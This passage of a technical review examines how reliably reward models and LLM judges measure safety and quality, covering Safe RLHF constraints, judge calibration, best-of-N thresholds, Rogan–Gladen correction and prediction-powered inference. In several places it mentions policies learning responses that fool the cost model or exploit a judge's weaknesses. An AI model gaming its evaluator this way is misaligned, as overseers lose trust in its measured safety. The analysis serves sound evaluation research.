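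The human labels are also limited, since crowdworkers may overlook the same harms in the evaluation as in the training data. The share of responses judged safe also depends on the prompts. When Peng and colleagues tested a published Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B on mostly different prompts, GPT-4 judged only 51% of its responses safe.

### Limiting the share of failures

Peng and colleagues count any negative cost as zero so that safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The policy with 70% of responses at −5 and 30% at +5 then has an average penalty of 1.5 instead of −2. Safe responses train the policy only for helpfulness, while unsafe ones also train it to lower cost. The multiplier keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as any response in the batch is unsafe.

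| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | Peng and colleagues' method | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Peng and colleagues' method | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

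Safe RLHF produced more safe responses by both measures. The cost model's figures are less convincing than GPT-4's because the same cost model supplied the penalty during training. GPT-4 judged responses to different prompts, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't directly measure the cost model's errors. But for Alpaca-7B, this gap widened from 20 percentage points before training to 39 afterward. The policy may have learned to write unsafe responses that the cost model accepts, or its training may have carried over poorly to the prompts used in the GPT-4 evaluation.

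Peng and colleagues' penalty still doesn't determine the share of responses that fail, since 1% of responses with a cost of 10 add as much to the penalty as 10% with a cost of 1. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs. For every cost level, the trained policy must be no more likely than a reference policy to produce a response above that level. Since the cost model rejects responses with a cost above zero, this limits the share of rejected responses, but only to the reference policy's share.

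*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) provides a probabilistic guarantee that a policy meets a constraint on average cost. This doesn't limit how often the policy fails, so one with 30% unsafe responses could pass with near certainty.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) does limit a share directly. It studies fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new task. Its safety dataset contains prompts with safe replies, and it allows fine-tuning to lower the model's log-probability by more than 0.1 for at most 5% of those replies.

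Training can't use this count directly, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count the same and so gives no direction for improvement. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller. If Δ is a reply's loss in log-probability, it contributes

max(1 + 10 × (Δ − 0.1), 0),

and the average contribution must not exceed 0.05. We can simplify the formula to 10Δ for replies that lost probability and zero for the rest. The rule is therefore similar to Peng and colleagues' penalty, since improvements on some replies can't offset losses on others. But it also has a limit strict enough to guarantee the 5%.

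The method was tested with fine-tuning data in which half the examples were harmful. Before fine-tuning, a safety classifier flagged 35% of Qwen-3.5-4B's responses to harmful prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 55–64%, depending on the task, while the method kept it at 34–36%. On grade-school maths, however, the model reached only 27% accuracy with the method, compared with 63% after ordinary fine-tuning.

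The 5% limit did not keep harmful responses below 5%, because it applies to the probability of fixed replies and not to what the model writes. Entesari and Fazlyab leave to future work a version that uses a reward model to score the model's own responses.

Even that version would limit only the responses that the reward model rejects. If it may reject at most 5% of responses, the unacceptable share can be as high as 5%/(1 − f). By our calculation, this is 6.25% when f is 20% and about 17.5% when f is 71%, as in the second row of the first table. When f is 96%, the limit guarantees nothing. Developers would have to measure f again on the trained policy to know what the constraint had achieved.

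### Errors that do not damage training

A reward model's errors don't all affect training equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the usual way to train a language model on scores. In the simplest version of their model, each response has a weight that determines its probability, and the weight changes at the rate

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

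Training makes responses with above-average scores more likely, with the already common ones gaining probability fastest. Shang and colleagues use this to sort the reward model's errors by their effect on the true reward.

| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful | The policy can settle on the bad response |
| A common bad response scores above average but below the best | Harmful | The policy can spend a long time on it before improving |
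| A wrong score is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | The response tends to lose probability anyway |
| A rare response gets a wrong score | Benign | The response has little influence on training |
| A common, mediocre response scores too low | Can be beneficial | The policy moves directly towards the best response |

Suppose a policy gives a mediocre response 20% of the time, the best response 1% of the time and a bad response otherwise, and their true rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1. If the reward model scores all three correctly, we calculate that the mediocre response's weight initially grows about 17 times as fast as the best one's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response, and the best one then has only a small advantage over the average. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response gains weight.

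In this classification, the beneficial error is a score that is too low, so the same reward model could help train a policy and still wrongly reject acceptable responses. False acceptances are either harmful or benign. Whether falsely accepting a rare response is benign also depends on how long training lasts. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the initial probability a response must have for the error to be benign shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A rare response that fools the reward model could therefore still come to dominate the policy's output during long training.

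The proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified policy and exactly calculated updates, so Shang and colleagues also ran experiments with real language models. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked whether a reward model's ranking accuracy predicted how much the policy improved, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. An adjusted accuracy that ignored wrong rankings likely to be harmless usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But the adjusted accuracy's correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

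A second experiment tested the harm from rewarding mediocre responses. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, had to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb. When one instruction was much easier, the policy could end up learning only that one if it earned half a point for each. It could learn both if it earned a reward only for following both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the policy learned both instructions quickly with half points but failed to with the stricter reward.

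### Whether a calibrated judge stays calibrated

If training changes which errors matter, developers need to know whether a judge remains accurate on the responses the policy learns to write. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured this during training. Its judge estimates the probability that the final answer to a maths problem is correct. The judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct.

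The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters, built by the researchers' own company. They ask it the same question with the options in both orders, average the two probabilities p, and convert the result with

σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b).

They fitted a and b to labels made without human judgment, by checking answers against known solutions. They say the judge needs about a hundred labels, but the version used in training had 1,024, all for answers written by four other language models. They then kept a and b fixed while training Qwen3-1.7B.

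Over 100 training steps, the policy wrote 25,600 answers. The judge's probabilities differed from the share of correct answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 points for a judge that used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. The first judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to write wrong answers that the judge rated as likely to be correct.

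The policy's accuracy on a separate test, MATH500, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% it reached when trained on the correct answers. Training with random rewards raised accuracy to only 72.8%, so the improvement came from the judge's scores rather than from training alone.

The judge did worse when the researchers trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems that the policy had initially solved in at most three of eight attempts. On average, the judge gave answers a 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, so by our calculation only about 58% of the answers it accepted were correct. Its false-acceptance rate stayed stable, but the run lasted only 50 steps, so the policy had little time to find answers that exploit the judge.

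The difficulty of the problems may explain much of the overconfidence. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. If the judge separates right from wrong answers equally well on harder problems, a score that corresponds to a 50% chance of being correct in the calibration data corresponds to only about 27% when 17% of answers are correct. A judge can therefore become miscalibrated because the prompts change, even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

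Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tested this during training. On a fixed set of programming answers, refitting a and b with 100 labels reduced the average gap from 14.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The training results come from one run per reward, only on maths, with a judge far larger than the policy. They don't show whether the judge would stay calibrated through longer training, or with a policy as capable as the judge.

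## How a reliability level is computed from the reward model's own verdicts

An operator can try to measure how good a policy is by generating many responses and counting how many the reward model accepts. This is cheap because nobody has to read the responses. But the share that passes, called the observed acceptance rate a, depends on the reward model's errors as well as on the policy:

a = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

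As before, p is the share of the policy's responses that are acceptable, and t and f are the true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates.

### What a count of acceptances measures

The policy in the first section wrote 600 acceptable responses out of 1,000, and its reward model had a t of 90% and an f of 20%. The reward model therefore accepted 62% of the responses. That is close to the 60% that were actually acceptable, but only because 80 false acceptances roughly offset 60 false rejections.

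On hard prompts, the policy writes so few acceptable responses that false rejections can't offset the false acceptances. With the same reward model and a p of 1%, a is 20.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that counting a judge's approvals generally overstates low accuracy and understates high accuracy. Its example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. By our calculation, that judge's approval rate is higher than the true accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75%.

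Rearranging the formula, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

a = f + (t − f) × p.

A policy with no acceptable responses still has an acceptance rate of f. If p rises by 10 percentage points, a rises by only 10 × (t − f) points, and t − f can be very small. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade another model's answers to exam questions. For one judge, t − f was 0.40 on maths but 0.09 on biology, where the confidence interval included zero. That judge's approval rate would hardly change if the biology answers got much better.

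The same count can also have different explanations. Suppose the reward model accepts 5% of responses. It could be judging perfectly a policy that is right 5% of the time, wrongly accepting 5% of the responses of a policy that is never right, or accepting a tenth of the acceptable responses, and no others, from a policy that is right half the time. Generating more responses measures the acceptance rate *a* more precisely but doesn't show which explanation is true.

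*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a commercial agent's conversations. It concludes that when such a judge reports no defects, nobody can bound the true defect rate without independent human labels.

### Finding the hard prompts

Rho and Lee use counts of acceptances to decide how strict best-of-N should be. Rho (2025), in *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, a single-author version of the same work, gives the procedure. It begins by looking for hard prompts:

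1. The operator chooses the lowest share of acceptable responses that a reasonable policy should achieve, here 5%, and a significance level, here 1%.
2. The policy generates 150 responses to each candidate prompt.
3. The reward model scores them, and the operator counts the scores above zero.
4. The operator calculates how likely such a low count, or a lower one, would be if each response had a 5% chance of scoring above zero. If the answer is below 1%, the prompt counts as hard.

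In the film-review experiment, the candidates were 500 review openings. We calculated which counts pass the test.

| Responses accepted out of 150 | Chance of a count this low at 5% | Prompt counts as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.4% | Yes |
| 2 | 1.8% | No |

A prompt therefore counts as hard only if the reward model accepts at most one of its 150 responses.

Rho then pools the scores of all the responses to hard prompts. Let F(r) be the share of these scores at or below r. The reliability level is F(0), the share of individual responses to hard prompts that the reward model rejects.

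Since no hard prompt has more than one accepted response, F(0) is at least 149/150, or 99.3%. The test's settings guarantee this minimum for any reward model and any policy, as long as at least one prompt passes. A reward model that rejected everything would classify every prompt as hard and have a reliability level of 100%.

The guaranteed minimum also changes with the number of responses. With 1,000 responses per prompt and the same 5% and 1%, we calculate that a prompt could have up to 34 acceptances and still count as hard, so the minimum would fall to 96.6%. Testing the same reward model more thoroughly could therefore lower its reliability level.

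### Prompts on which the judge is lenient

A hard prompt is defined by p, the share of responses that are acceptable, but the test counts the responses the reward model accepts. If the policy can't write an acceptable response to a prompt, every acceptance is an error, and the prompt passes the test only if the reward model makes very few such errors. The table shows our own calculation for such prompts.

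| False-acceptance rate f on the prompt | Expected acceptances out of 150 | Chance that the prompt counts as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 99% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 56% |
| 2% | 3 | 20% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 15 | 0.0002% |

A prompt with no acceptable responses and an f of 10% is as hard as a prompt can be, but it will almost never count as hard. The calibration therefore leaves out the prompts on which the reward model is most likely to accept a bad response.

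The test can also select prompts that aren't hard. A reward model that penalizes alarming words might accept none of 150 responses to the novelist's question about picking locks, even if people would have accepted most of them.

Rho describes calibrating on hard prompts as conservative, because false acceptances become more common there as N grows. That would be right if people had identified the hard prompts. When they are identified by the reward model's scores, they are the prompts with low scores, where an unacceptable response is least likely to score above zero. Iyengar found that a language model that checks software patches tends to be lenient on easy tasks, so an error rate measured on the tasks with the lowest scores would be too low for the others.

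The same 150 responses determine both which prompts count as hard and what F(0) is, which lowers the apparent acceptance rate further. Suppose the reward model accepts 2% of responses to a prompt in the long run. The prompt counts as hard only if at most one of its 150 responses is accepted, and when that happens, its measured acceptance rate averages 0.5% by our calculation. New responses to the same prompt would be accepted four times as often. An operator can avoid this by choosing the prompts with one set of responses and computing F from another. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which certifies changes that an AI proposes to a system's specifications, takes this precaution by testing the selected candidate on fresh samples.

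### From the reliability level to a threshold

To offset the extra chances of a false acceptance in best-of-N, Rho raises the threshold as N grows. The highest of N independent scores is at or below a threshold τ only if all N scores are, which has probability F(τ)^N. The method chooses the threshold that makes this equal to the reliability level:

F(τ)^N = F(0).

Solving for the threshold gives the score at quantile F(0)^(1/N) of the pooled scores. If that score is negative, the method uses zero instead. With this threshold, the reward model should reject the best of N responses to a hard prompt as often as it rejects a single response under the sign rule.

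The next table lists the thresholds from the film-review experiment. The last column is our own calculation of how rarely a pooled score exceeds each threshold if F(0) is exactly 149/150. If F(0) is higher, such scores are even rarer.

| N | Threshold | Scores above it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.260 | 1 in 600 |
| 8 | 0.380 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 12 | 0.517 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 16 | 0.599 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 20 | 0.659 | 1 in 3,000 |
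| 24 | 0.698 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 28 | 0.727 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 32 | 0.748 | 1 in 4,800 |

The method arrives at 0.748 only because very few of the pooled scores are higher. By the outside-option formula, 68% of labellers would accept a response with a true reward of 0.748, but the method doesn't aim for that or any other share.

The equation fixes how often the reward model accepts the winner, whether or not the winner is acceptable. Suppose 0.5% of the policy's responses to a hard prompt are acceptable. A set of 32 responses then contains an acceptable one 15% of the time, but the threshold lets the system return a response only 0.67% of the time. The system will therefore reject most of the acceptable responses that the extra sampling finds. An operator may want this if false acceptances are very harmful, but F(0) doesn't measure how often the system is right.

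The formula also gives a strange result for a reward model that makes no mistakes on the calibration prompts. If the model accepts none of the pooled responses, F(0) is 100% and the calculated threshold is the highest pooled score. That score is zero or below, so the method uses a threshold of zero, which is the sign rule. On a prompt outside the calibration set with no acceptable responses and an f of 10%, best-of-32 would then falsely accept a response 97% of the time.

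A raised threshold helps on such prompts, but less than the reliability level suggests. Suppose scores on every prompt follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and 1 in 150 is above zero on a typical hard prompt. On the lenient prompt, all the scores are higher by the same amount, so that 10% are above zero. We calculate that about 1% are then above the threshold for N = 32, and best-of-32 ends in a false acceptance 27% of the time. This is far below the 97% with a threshold of zero, but about 40 times the intended 0.67%.

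### How few scores set the threshold

A quantile this extreme is hard to estimate. The top 1 in 32 scores largely determine the result of best-of-32, but the threshold for N = 32 has a tail probability about 150 times smaller.

Each hard prompt contributes at most one positive score to the pool, and about one in 32 positive scores lies above the threshold for N = 32. Even if all 500 candidate prompts had been hard, at most about 16 scores would have been above the threshold. With 100 hard prompts there would be at most about three, and with fewer than 32 the threshold would depend on the single highest score.

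Three scores are too few to estimate precisely how common such scores are. If the pool contains three, the 95% Poisson interval for the number expected in a pool of that size is 0.6 to 8.8. The true chance of accepting the best of 32 responses could then be between 0.14% and 2%, instead of the intended 0.67%. This range reflects only chance and doesn't include the error from leaving out lenient prompts.

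Gui and colleagues suggest judging how a reward model behaves at the very top of its range by plotting, on a logarithmic scale, how quickly incorrect responses become rarer as the score rises. The plot can help distinguish normal errors from heavy-tailed ones, but it requires knowing which responses are incorrect, so the reward model's own verdicts are not enough.

### Checking for an acceptable response after each batch

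Generating all 32 responses is wasteful if one of the first few is good enough. Rho and Lee therefore divide the responses into batches and check after each one, a method they call best of mini-N in-loop. With L batches of n responses, it works as follows:

1. The policy generates a batch of n responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system finds the highest-scoring response so far, including those from earlier batches.
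3. It compares that score with the threshold for the total number of responses so far.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the system returns the response and stops. Otherwise, it generates another batch.
5. If no response has passed after L batches, the system either returns the best one anyway or declines to answer.

With two batches of 16, the threshold is 0.599 at the first check and 0.748 at the second. A response that scores 0.7 passes if it arrives in the first batch but fails in the second, so the same 32 responses can lead to an answer or a refusal depending on their order.

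This also changes the reliability level. Each threshold would give a rejection rate of F(0) if the system checked only once, but the system has L chances to accept. Because the thresholds rise, a response that fails its first check will also fail the later ones. The system therefore rejects everything exactly when every response in each batch l scores at or below τ(l), the threshold for n × l responses.

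By the definition of the threshold, F(τ(l))^(n × l) = F(0). Taking the l-th root gives the probability that all n responses in batch l fail:

F(τ(l))^n = F(0)^(1/l).

The batches are independent, so multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the system rejects everything:

F(0)^(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L).

We derived this ourselves. The table shows the resulting chance of accepting a response to a hard prompt at the experiment's reliability level and at a lower one.

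| Number of checks | Exponent | Acceptance if F(0) = 149/150 | Acceptance if F(0) = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0% | 15% |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.4% | 20% |
| 8 | 2.72 | 1.8% | 25% |

When F(0) is 149/150, acceptance is 2.7 times as likely with eight checks as with one. The probability is still small, so calibration errors probably matter more in this experiment. At a lower reliability level, the increase would be hard to ignore.

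This is a known problem in statistics when people repeat a test as data come in. In a simulation, *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* repeatedly applied a test designed for one use to candidates with success probabilities of 0.890 and 0.899, both just below the required level. The test wrongly passed them in 56 and 190 of 1,000 runs, respectively. Correcting for repeated checks requires more samples. For a good candidate, with a success probability of 0.98, the uncorrected test typically needed 54 samples, while an otherwise similar corrected test needed 240.

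A simple correction to Rho and Lee's method is to use the final threshold, 0.748, at every check. The system then accepts a response only if at least one of the 32 scores is above 0.748, and the rejection rate is F(0) again, however many checks there are. The drawback is that fewer prompts stop early.

This correction assumes that the policy generates each batch without regard to the earlier ones. Many systems instead show the policy why its last attempt failed and ask it to try again, so it may find responses that exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a stopping rule that allows for this feedback, but the rule requires records of past runs in which every proposal has a true label.

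They use these records to calculate an e-value for each new proposal, which measures the evidence that the proposal is correct. The e-value averages at most 1 for wrong proposals, so a wrong proposal has at most a 1 in 80 chance of reaching 80. An operator who wants at most a 10% chance of a false acceptance over eight rounds can require an e-value of at least 80 in each round, because 8/80 is 10%. Their formula can't produce an e-value higher than the number of wrong proposals recorded for that round plus one, so by our calculation, each round needs at least 79 recorded wrong proposals for an e-value to reach 80.

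### One threshold for many prompts

The threshold comes from scores pooled across hard prompts, but users ask one question at a time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores are offset between prompts, so the same threshold can be strict for one question and lenient for another.

If the pooled scores represent the prompts that users send, pooling keeps the average rejection rate with one check at or above F(0). F_x(τ) is the share of scores on prompt x at or below the threshold τ, so the chance that all N responses fail is F_x(τ)^N. The bound holds because raising to the power N is convex, so averaging F_x(τ)^N over prompts gives at least as high a value as averaging F_x(τ) first and then raising the result to the power N.

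But that average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 1 in 4,800 pooled scores is above the threshold for N = 32, and all the scores above it come from one of 50 prompts. On that prompt, about 1% of scores are above the threshold, and best-of-32 accepts a response 29% of the time. On the other 49 prompts, it never accepts one. The average acceptance rate is 0.57%, below the intended 0.67%, so the calibration appears to have worked.

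Iyengar measured a related effect in a model that scores software patches. A correct patch outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but only 75% when they came from the same task. Pooling the tasks made the scores look more informative about individual patches than they were, because tasks with more correct patches tended to have higher average scores. Iyengar's method therefore estimates a separate offset for each task.

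Kalayci and colleagues set a separate threshold for each prompt from that prompt's own scores, but unlike Rho and Lee's threshold of zero, these thresholds are not linked to labellers' judgements.

### What the method achieved on film reviews

Rho tested two ways of using the method on the film-review task. The "alignment guardrail" uses the raised thresholds and is meant for cases where a bad answer would have serious consequences. The "inference accelerator" keeps the threshold at zero to save time. Both used two batches of 16 responses, and Rho compared them against ordinary best-of-32 with the sign rule.

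| | Best-of-32 | Guardrail | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable, accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable, rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Unacceptable, rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Precision | 88% | 94% | 87% |
| Acceptable winners that were accepted | 95% | 66% | 95% |
| Unacceptable winners that were accepted | 54% | 16% | 54% |

The guardrail reduced false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, and it rejected unacceptable responses at a higher rate than acceptable ones. Randomly discarding 70% of the responses that best-of-32 accepted would also have left about 63 false acceptances, but only about 460 acceptable responses, compared with the guardrail's 1,053.

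Part of the 70% reduction comes from returning fewer responses. Best-of-32 accepted 1,749 responses, while the guardrail accepted 1,116. Among accepted responses, the unacceptable share fell from 12.0% to 5.6%, a reduction of 53%. The 53% reduction is the better figure for a user deciding how far to trust an answer they have received.

The system rejected 548 acceptable responses, up from 74. Compared with best-of-32, the guardrail returned 486 fewer acceptable responses and 147 fewer unacceptable ones, a loss of about 3.3 acceptable responses for each unacceptable one avoided. By our calculation, the guardrail is worthwhile if an unacceptable response does more than 3.3 times as much harm as an acceptable one does good, counting a refusal as neutral. A medical chatbot could easily meet that condition, but a tool that suggests film-review endings probably wouldn't.

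Rho calls the loss in quality negligible because the mean true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That average probably includes the best response to each prompt even when the guardrail rejected it, since a higher threshold should otherwise have raised the average. It therefore leaves out the main drawback for users, who get no answer for 44% of prompts, compared with 13% under best-of-32.

The experiment didn't include best-of-32 with a raised threshold, which would have shown whether the batches improve reliability. They probably don't. The raised threshold accounts for the improvement, and the batches save time. The accelerator used the same two batches with a threshold of zero and had 225 false acceptances, slightly more than best-of-32. If both systems were given the same 32 responses, best-of-32 with a threshold of 0.748 would accept a response only on prompts where the guardrail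 also accepted one, because the guardrail has the same final threshold and an additional, easier check.

The accelerator reduced the average time per prompt by 23%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, with almost the same error rates as best-of-32. With a threshold of zero, stopping early doesn't change which prompts get an answer, because the system goes on to the second batch whenever the first contains no positive score. The answer itself may differ, since the system may return the best of 16 responses instead of the best of 32. The accelerator is therefore worthwhile for an operator who already accepts the sign rule's errors.

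Each of the three columns adds up to 2,000, not the stated 1,000 prompts, so the mismatch isn't limited to best-of-32. If the experiment counted each prompt twice, the percentages would stay the same but be less certain than they appear.

The results also show that the reliability level describes little of the guardrail's behaviour. With F(0) at its minimum of 149/150 and two checks, the guardrail should accept a response on about 1% of hard prompts. Even if all 2,000 cases had been hard prompts, that would be about 20 acceptances, including correct ones. The guardrail made 63 false acceptances, so by our calculation at least 43 came either from prompts that the calibration doesn't cover or from a threshold that was too low for the hard prompts.

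## Correcting a reliability estimate with human labels

An operator who knows a reward model's error rates can solve the last section's formula for the true acceptable share:

p = (a − f) / (t − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The operator measures t and f on a calibration set of responses that have both a reward-model score and a human label. For the policy in the first section, a is 62%, f is 20% and t is 90%, so p is 42/70, or 60%, the correct value.

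Most of the studies below test language-model judges rather than reward models. The algebra is the same for any judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict, including a reward model with the sign rule, but the error rates measured for language-model judges don't apply to reward models.

### Why the correction can be unstable

On hard prompts, nearly all acceptances are false, so a small error in f can shift the estimate by more than the quantity the operator wants to measure. If 1% of responses are acceptable, the same reward model accepts 20.7% of them. By our calculation, an operator who measures f as 19% instead of its true value of 20% gets an estimate of 2.4%. One who measures it as 21% gets −0.4%, and would normally report zero.

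Dividing by t − f makes errors larger. If a is off by 1 percentage point, the estimate of p is off by 1.4 points when t − f is 0.7, and by 11 points when t − f is 0.09, as it is for one of Fiedler's judges on biology. If t equals f, the judge accepts good and bad responses at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about p.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the estimate:

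[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)².

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge has assessed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable responses in the calibration set. More verdicts from the judge reduce only the first term, so reducing the other two requires people to label more responses.

### How many labels the correction needs

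The cost model in *Safe RLHF* classified 85.83% of test responses correctly. Crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the final policy's responses harmful. If the cost model were equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, it would flag 85.83% of the harmful ones and 14.17% of the harmless ones, or about 16% of all responses.

The correction turns 16% into 2.45% if the operator knows the error rates exactly. If the operator estimates the 14.17% from 100 human-labelled harmless responses, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of 6.8 percentage points. After the division, this error alone gives the corrected share a margin of about 9 points, so the operator would know only that the harmful share is between zero and about 12%. Reducing the corrected share's margin to 1 point would take about 8,700 labelled harmless responses. These are our calculations.

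The operator would do better to ignore the cost model and estimate the share of harmful responses from human labels alone. Labelling 100 randomly chosen responses would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and labelling about 920 would reduce it to 1 point.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. A judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be at least 85.4% accurate to make the estimate more precise, and at 85.4% it does so only if the true share is 50%. Using the same condition, we calculated that a judge with 85.83% accuracy makes the estimate more precise if the true share is between 39% and 61%. That range includes the 53.08% harmful share of the model that Dai and colleagues started from. If the harmful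 share were 2.45%, the judge would have to be about 97.8% accurate.

None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

Operators can get more from a fixed number of labels by dividing them unevenly between the two classes. For a fairly accurate judge, the paper recommends about (1/a − 1) × √(f/(1 − t)) unacceptable responses for each acceptable one. If a is 20.7%, f is 20% and t is 90%, the ratio is about five to one. But a response's class is unknown until a person labels it, and an operator who looks for acceptable responses among easier prompts may measure a different t from the t that applies to hard prompts.

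### Starting from the human labels instead

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate t and f. It measures how far the judge's count differs from the human count on a small sample, and assumes that the difference is the same elsewhere. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the procedure, which works as follows for a reward model:

1. The operator draws a random sample of the policy's responses, and people label them.
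2. The reward model judges these responses and many unlabelled ones from the same policy.
3. The operator calculates the share of unlabelled responses that the reward model accepts.
4. The operator subtracts the difference between the reward model's acceptance rate and the human acceptance rate on the labelled sample.

Suppose people accept 57 of 100 labelled responses and the reward model accepts 60 of the same 100. It also accepts 62% of 10,000 unlabelled responses. The reward model overcounted by 3 points on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 3, or 59%.

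A refinement called PPI++ lets the operator choose how much weight to give the reward model:

p = human acceptance rate + λ × (reward model's rate on unlabelled responses − its rate on labelled ones).

In the example, the estimate is (57 + 2λ)%. With λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human estimate alone. The reward model accepted a slightly smaller share of the labelled responses than of the rest, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than average. In the long run, 87% of the responses this reward model accepts are acceptable, compared with 16% of those it rejects, so each additional response it accepts rather than rejects corresponds to about 0.71 more acceptable responses on average. When there are many unlabelled responses, 0.71 is also the best value of λ, and it gives an estimate of 58.4%.

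If the judge's verdicts are uninformative, the best λ is close to zero and the operator is left with the human estimate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate does not reduce to the human estimate in this case. The table shows the 95% margins of error we calculated for 100 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited verdicts. The margins in the last column are rough, because 100 responses would contain only two or three harmful ones.

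| Method | Reward model from the first section, 60% acceptable | *Safe RLHF* cost model, 2.45% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.6 points | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.6 points | ±9.5 points |
| PPI | ±7.3 points | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±6.8 points | ±2.9 points |

With PPI++, 100 human labels are as informative as about 200 when combined with the reward model, but only as informative as about 110 when combined with the cost model. A judge with 86% accuracy helps little in measuring a failure that occurs in 2.45% of responses.

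*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. It also proves that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as a standard estimator can be with the same yes-or-no data. In its simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on each class, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

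The paper also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. It used human votes for a tenth of the comparisons and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 for the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which at the upper end covers almost every possible win rate.

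The published comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human votes alone. A tenth of the data was 41 to 49 votes, which by our calculation would give an interval width of 0.24 to 0.26, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for workers' ratings. Estimates that combined a judge's predictions with some of the ratings were typically no more precise than estimates from those ratings alone, and their intervals were wider for every number of labels tested. A constant fitted to the workers' ratings alone had about as little average bias as the judge's calibrated scores, so low average bias doesn't show that the judge's scores are informative.

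A reward model may help more if the operator uses its scores instead of their signs. A response that scores 3 is more likely to be acceptable than one that scores 0.1, but the sign rule counts both as acceptable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* extends the method by using the labelled responses to estimate how the average human rating changes with the judge's score. In simulations where that relationship was curved, a flexible fit gave narrower intervals than PPI++.

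### Limiting the possible error rates

With few labels, the measured values of t and f can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts t and f each to a range, and looks for the values of p, t and f that make all the observed counts most probable under that restriction.

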